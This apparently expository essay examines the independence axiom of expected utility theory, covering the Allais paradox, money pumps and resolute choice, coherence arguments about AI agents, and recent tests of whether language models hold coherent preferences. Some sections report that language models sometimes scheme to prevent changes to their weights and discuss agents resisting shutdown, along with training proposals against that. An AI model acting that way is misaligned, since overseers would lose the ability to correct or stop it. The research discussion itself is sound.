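| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 2A | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. Set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, and let x be the utility of $5 million. Preferring 1A means 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x is below 1.1. Preferring 2B means 0.1x > 0.11, so x is above 1.1. No utility function fits both choices. The two problems differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, which is the same for both options within each problem, so under independence that difference shouldn't affect the choice.

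Lara Buchak, a philosopher, defends a theory that permits these choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the agent starts from the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and x = 2, then 1A is worth 1, 1B is worth 0.9901, 2A is worth 0.0121 and 2B is worth 0.02, which is Allais's pattern. (The theory doesn't help the parent. Her two outcomes are equally good, so there is no improvement to weigh and the toss is worth the same as either gift.)

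These preferences aren't weak by Academian's test. The agent in this example would accept a 0.4% risk of getting nothing to avoid 1B, since a 99.6% chance of $1 million is worth 0.992. This supports Kendiukhov's main complaint against Academian in the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), that the contextual strength reply covers only violations too small to matter.

Kendiukhov is less convincing on why Allais's pattern is rational. One of Kendiukhov's arguments is that a large safety net in the shared part of a gamble lets people take more risk in the rest. One commenter pointed out that this gets the pattern backwards, because people play safe when tickets 1–89 pay $1 million and take the risk when those tickets pay nothing. Another noted that such a safety net doesn't help someone who draws ticket 100.

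Kendiukhov also argues that the number of theories that have relaxed independence counts against it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that two of them, Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, describe how people choose rather than how they should. Buchak's theory, however, is about how people should choose.

### Can finer outcomes excuse anything?

Thornley thinks that describing outcomes in more detail also deals with the Allais paradox. Getting nothing may be much more disappointing after turning down a certain million. In that case "$0 with extra disappointment" is a different outcome from $0, and someone who chooses 1A and 2B hasn't violated independence.

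Kendiukhov objects that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If outcomes can include any feeling or fact about the situation, no pattern of choices could violate the axiom, so it can't be used to show that anyone is irrational. If outcomes are only things like money or lives saved, the axiom has content, but people who make the Allais choices violate it, and Kendiukhov thinks they do so reasonably.

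This is right about outcomes that can include the whole lottery, but counting disappointment as part of an outcome implies a strong claim about how bad it is. If $5 million is twice as good as $1 million, the disappointed $0 must have a utility below −9. The disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as losing the million itself, and the person's other choices may well contradict that.

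One commenter suggested removing the disappointment by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser what it received. Someone who still chose 1A and 2B couldn't be avoiding disappointment. Thornley knew of no such study, though another commenter reported that they would still make the same choices. Thoma makes a similar point without an experiment, arguing that we can imagine an agent that cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences, and that it is not obvious what is wrong with such an agent.

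Fallenstein would limit outcomes to features of the world that the agent cares about. In her view, a parent's coin toss is such a feature but the fact that each child "had a 50% probability" is not, so nobody can aim for that probability. This limit gives the independence axiom some content, but an agent that cares about risk itself will reject it.

### Why should the other branch be irrelevant?

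Fallenstein also gave a positive argument for independence. She imagines a perfect reasoner that chooses among complete plans, each specifying what to do in every possible situation. Suppose a being called Omega invites you to bet on a coin toss. You win $10,000 for correctly calling heads and $100 for correctly calling tails. But there is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, and then you get a book whatever you bet. Heads is the better bet if Omega is there, and your bet makes no difference if Omega is away, so you should bet on heads without needing to know which book it is.

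She compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of a test would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it unchanged, you should already think it more likely than you do. Likewise, if one possible discovery would make a plan more attractive and the other wouldn't make it less so, you should already find the plan more attractive than you do. The comparison is persuasive for the book and makes the axiom more appealing, but it doesn't prove the axiom. Someone with Allais's preferences thinks the shared tickets do matter, because they decide whether the million is certain.

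In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond tried to do better by looking at choices made in stages. He required that an agent carry out the plans it makes (dynamic consistency) and that at each step it consider only what is still possible (consequentialism, unrelated to the moral theory of that name). These two requirements, together with some technical assumptions, imply independence.

Thoma illustrates the argument with an agent called Frieda, who has Allais's preferences. In the second problem, Frieda first learns whether her ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets nothing; otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She would face the same choice at this point in the first problem, so if only what is still possible matters, she must choose the same way in both. Suppose she takes the certain million. Then in the second problem she ends up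 with 2A, although at the start she preferred 2B. She would even have paid beforehand to commit herself to the gamble, which she could have chosen later for free. Paying for something one could have had or kept for free is called falling for a money pump.

### Sticking to the plan

Frieda can avoid the loss by planning to take the gamble and then taking it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start and follows the best one without reconsidering at each step. It gives up Hammond's second requirement and keeps the first. Kendiukhov's case that an agent can safely drop independence relies mainly on resolute choice, because the money pump works only on someone who abandons a plan halfway.

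Kendiukhov first thought that a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and plans around them, was safe too. Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free, and Kendiukhov added a correction. Frieda's payment to bind herself is an example.

Thornley also passed on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. If Frieda still prefers the certain million when she has to choose, she acts against her own preference, and if her preference has changed, resolute choice doesn't defend the preferences she started with.

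According to Thoma, the argument from staged choices fails to establish independence whether or not Frieda's ends include the gambles themselves. If they do, she is pursuing her ends at every step, and it is hard to show that her changing choices are irrational. If her ends are only the outcomes, then a preference between gambles is just a view about means, and she can set it aside to follow her plan. This seems right, but in the second case it isn't clear why Frieda should trust the preference she had at the start over the one she has later.

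After the toss, Machina's mother no longer wants another one, because Benjamin has already had his chance. The result is the same if the outcomes include how the treat was assigned, because "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" already has the higher utility and tossing again would add nothing. A mother who considered only who might still get the treat would want another toss after every toss.

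### Does maximizing growth violate independence?

Kendiukhov's own answer to Gustafsson comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. In this approach, the value of a gamble depends on how fast it makes one person's wealth grow over time, rather than on the average result across many people. Suppose each toss of a coin either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so almost everyone who keeps staking everything eventually loses nearly all of it.

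When gains multiply like this, maximizing growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. When gains are fixed sums that add up, an agent following Peters's approach maximizes expected wealth instead. Kendiukhov concludes that the agent violates independence, because it evaluates a gamble differently depending on the process it belongs to. But its goal never changes, so it can stick to its plans.

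Several commenters denied that this violates independence. They argued that an agent with a fixed logarithmic utility would also bet differently as the available bets changed, yet it satisfies the axiom by construction. Kendiukhov answered that the two agents differ when gains add rather than compound. Suppose someone with $100,000 is offered an even chance of winning $60,000 or losing $50,000. The bet raises expected wealth by $5,000 but lowers the expected logarithm, because 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than 1. One of the commenters replied that the difference vanishes for small bets, and that for large ones, ignoring risk is a poor way to make wealth grow.

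Even if the agents choose differently, Kendiukhov hasn't shown that growth is a good example of safely dropping independence. Kendiukhov says that the agent cares about the process as well as the probabilities of final wealth. If the process is part of the outcome, this is the same refinement that Kendiukhov calls empty when others use it. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply to the agent, regardless of independence, because the theorem assumes that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Another commenter noted that sticking to a plan proves nothing by itself, since agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans. Kendiukhov would need a case in which reconsidering halfway would tempt the agent to abandon its growth plan.

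### Caring about what didn't happen

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, went further in a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes, calling expected utility maximization "a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It chooses the best policy for all its possible observations and follows that policy whatever it observes.

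In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would love. They evaluate a plan by multiplying their expected utilities, which favours plans that leave neither badly off. Suppose California is worth 0.5 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the other values are as follows.

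| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Atlanta | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.476 |

Without the possible job, they choose Boston, but with it they plan on Atlanta if the offer falls through, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, but nobody can exploit it by offering them Boston for a fee after the bad news, because they still count the chance that Bob had.

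The same rule gives the parent a reason to toss the coin. Suppose a child's utility is 1 with the car, 0.5 if the other child has it and can give lifts, and 0 if there is no car. A sure gift scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the toss scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The lottery with a 2% chance of no car scores about 0.54, so this parent would accept the risk, although Academian replies that she must refuse it.

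But independence fails here because Alice and Bob multiply their expected utilities. If they added them, they would choose Boston with or without the chance of a job, whether or not they were updateless. One commenter noted more generally that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses its policy. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, recalled that doubts about independence had helped inspire it, but his original write-up still used expected utility, as a placeholder, for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. An updateless agent never agrees to consider only what is still possible, so it lacks Hammond's reason for accepting independence, but being updateless isn't a reason to violate the axiom.

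## What does the theorem show about how AI agents will behave?

*VNM expected utility theory* is about rational choice in general, and the only AI in the discussion under it is the imaginary one with the light. Academian said a little more in a later comment to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, in the early 2010s. Muehlhauser had written that under the independence axiom, someone who prefers an apple to an orange must still prefer the apple when the same bit of extra apple is added to both.

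Academian replied that the axiom mixes probabilities, not goods. It requires someone who prefers an apple to an orange to also prefer a 72% chance of an apple to a 72% chance of an orange, if they get a cat otherwise in both cases. That person can still prefer an orange and 0.2 apples to 1.2 apples without violating the axiom, because they may not want too much apple. Academian thought the mistake mattered partly because "utility-seeking AIs" might actually face versions of decision theorists' toy problems. Academian also doubted that a powerful AGI, an AI with general abilities, would make the Allais choices. Muehlhauser corrected his text.

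Academian gave no argument for that last guess, and we can't derive one from the theorem, because it doesn't show which agents will satisfy the axioms.

The post had a modest reception. LessWrong's topic page on the theorem lists it with 36 points and 52 comments, compared with 52 points and 76 comments for Fallenstein's. It came up again in the comments on a LessWrong post about how unintuitive utility is. Jsteinhardt complained there that, by the theorem, we should pay "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who promises an astronomical reward that we will almost certainly never get. This follows only if our utility keeps growing fast enough with the size of the reward. Another commenter took the complaint as an attack on continuity and linked to Academian's post. Jsteinhardt replied that the objection was to independence, that continuity was hard to object to, and that completeness and transitivity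 were "obvious". Later writing on AI rarely cites Academian, and the dispute there has been mostly about completeness.

### Will capable agents satisfy the axioms?

We need two further premises to predict AI behavior from the theorem. One is that capable agents will satisfy the axioms. The other is that an agent with a utility function will pursue goals in ways that worry people, such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

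The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the first premise in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that an agent that violates the axioms has "vulnerabilities" that cause it to lose resources for nothing, and that a self-improving AI would remove them. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences might pay a cent to have someone flip a switch and then another cent to have it flipped back. He thought that many different theorems pointed to expected utility as the only way to avoid such waste, so a sufficiently optimized agent would look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Such reasoning is called a coherence argument.

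Thornley objected in 2023 that no coherence theorems exist. He defines a coherence theorem as one proving that any agent we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. The VNM theorem and its relatives from Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms and don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cited, mentions dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson published money pumps against violations of all four VNM axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

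Academian never defends completeness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists goods that can't be compared as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If an agent were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

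Academian's contextual strength interpretation can't always treat such gaps as indifference. Call the egg A, a slightly worse version of it A−, and the album B. If someone can't rank either version of the egg against the album, and we count both gaps as indifference, then A ~ B and B ~ A−, so transitivity gives A ~ A−. This is harmless if the preference for A over A− is too weak to count. But someone might be unable to rank the album against the egg, with or without an added $10,000, in a context where $10,000 matters a great deal.

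An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with A and swaps it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. Then it swaps B for A−, a slightly worse version of A, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B, the album, then refuses to swap B for A−. He shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. This makes the rule easier to defend than resolute choice, which requires Frieda to take a gamble she no longer wants.

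The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better than what you have. This also prevents the loss, but an agent offered B for A, and then an improved egg for B, would refuse the first swap and never get the improved egg.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Thornley was attacking careless wording, since any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. Shah proposed a version that included the missing one: an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Thornley agreed with that version. Another commenter found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful AI system with incomplete preferences. Others answered that every comparison takes computation, so ranking everything may not be worthwhile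 for a real agent, and that carelessly filling the gaps in its preferences could create cycles, which really are exploitable.

Later in 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences would often want to get rid of them, even if nobody was trying to exploit it. We can think of such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto any trade. Suppose there are two members, and a fair coin decides which of two trades they will be offered. On heads, the first member gains 3 units of utility and the second loses 1. On tails, the roles are reversed. Each member vetoes the trade that would hurt them, so neither trade happens. If they agree before the flip to accept either trade, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A committee that makes enough deals like this ends up trading its members' interests at fixed rates, and its preferences are then complete.

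This argument seems to apply to AI better than a money pump does, because the agent gains something from changing even if nobody tries to exploit it. But it applies only to an agent that can bind its later self and whose preference gaps come from something like a committee. Developers may also want to preserve such gaps. Thornley has proposed training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they won't give anything up to prevent shutdown.

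In a separate paper, the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI. The first premise can fairly be called unproven rather than refuted.

### Does a utility function imply a goal?

Shah had disputed the second premise in 2018. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes expected utility if we assign utility 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The same method works for any behaviour, so if outcomes can be whole histories, having a utility function rules out no behaviour. Describing outcomes in enough detail can make the Allais choices consistent with expected utility for much the same reason.

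Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward consistency. An AI with inconsistent preferences about the world keeps losing things it wants, so it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent, and it gets better at achieving them as it does so. This doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no preferences about the world. Grace's reply works for an AI that already cares how the world turns out. The theorem doesn't show that an AI will care, but Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that it will.

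Anna Salamon, another co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asked whether this force always pushes minds in the same direction. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024), she notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any smart enough mind might converge on this behavior, or the models might be imitating our stories about AI. She suspects that several simple mathematical patterns for being a mind exist, and that each reinforces itself for a while in those who adopt it. People get better at whichever pattern they believe in, whether that is maximizing expected utility or something else.

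Salamon's tentative example is an economy, which has no fixed utility function but still grows more powerful. She credits Garrabrant with the point that an economy also violates independence. Someone who cares a lot about a possible flood spends money preparing for it and has less influence if the flood never comes, so adding a chance of a flood changes what the economy "wants" in the world without one. Salamon admits that she knows of no mathematics for how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but says she also knows of none for how a VNM agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

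Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest almost by definition, if "outcompete" means having more effect on that future. Salamon wasn't sure, and gave the example of a mind that cares only about one branch of mathematics. It might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision. Its successors would then have different goals from its own.

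### Do language models satisfy the axioms?

Researchers have begun to test the first premise on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

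The clearest result concerned transitivity. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test with real tasks, making 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). But some weaker models tended to favor an option because of its position, first or second. Without the most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

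Models' moral choices look less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of vignettes each, varying the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but only 8 if the model also had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. A single ranking fitted 10 of GPT-5.2's 12 sets, the most for any model.

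In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent the models are. They made seven versions of each of 100 original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. As an outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it. On average, 16 model configurations met this standard in 59.5% of comparisons. Larger models didn't reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller "mini" version. Letting a model reason first usually raised its score. The mini version rose from 54.1% to 74.3%, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

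These scores are hard to interpret. One small dip fails a whole ladder, while a model that ignored the differences between versions would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend, 58%. A dip also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are cyclic. If a model has a preferential gap between some outcome and several rungs of a ladder, it could choose arbitrarily between that outcome and each of those rungs, and the results could go up and down without violating transitivity.

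Most of these tests can't detect gaps because they force the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it doesn't rank the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) likewise reports nearly perfect completeness for most models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends", so a gap can show up. Even then, a model may fail to notice one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a description of someone's preferences that left some bundles of goods unranked. The models got every comparison with a definite answer right, but for the others they almost never answered that they couldn't decide.

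There is less evidence on the other two axioms. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes, and found that the difference was smaller in larger models. Independence and the other axioms together require the two to be equal. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering.

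In the gambling experiments, a small reasoning model called Qwen3 weighted probabilities at almost exactly their face value, which fits Academian's guess about the Allais choices. But when prompted to feel fear, the model gave even high probabilities little weight. Its weighting curve then had the same general shape as the one that produces Allais's pattern in Buchak's theory.

Continuity is harder to test. Buchanan and Foster found perfect or nearly perfect scores wherever they could measure it, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are only finitely many options. For example, a model that refuses a one-in-a-billion risk to its main goal might still accept a one-in-a-googol risk.

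### Do the utilities predict anything else?

A consistent ranking can still be a bad one. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This matters in practice if models act on such rankings. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, though naming a painting is still stating a preference rather than acting on it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that the rankings survived translation into seven languages and changes of wording, but that a model's deployment setting can reshape them.

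In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

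The entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit plea for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better on the ordinary ones. The sponsor did make a difference when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The models' rankings predicted which outcome they would pick from a pair, but not how hard they would work to bring it about.
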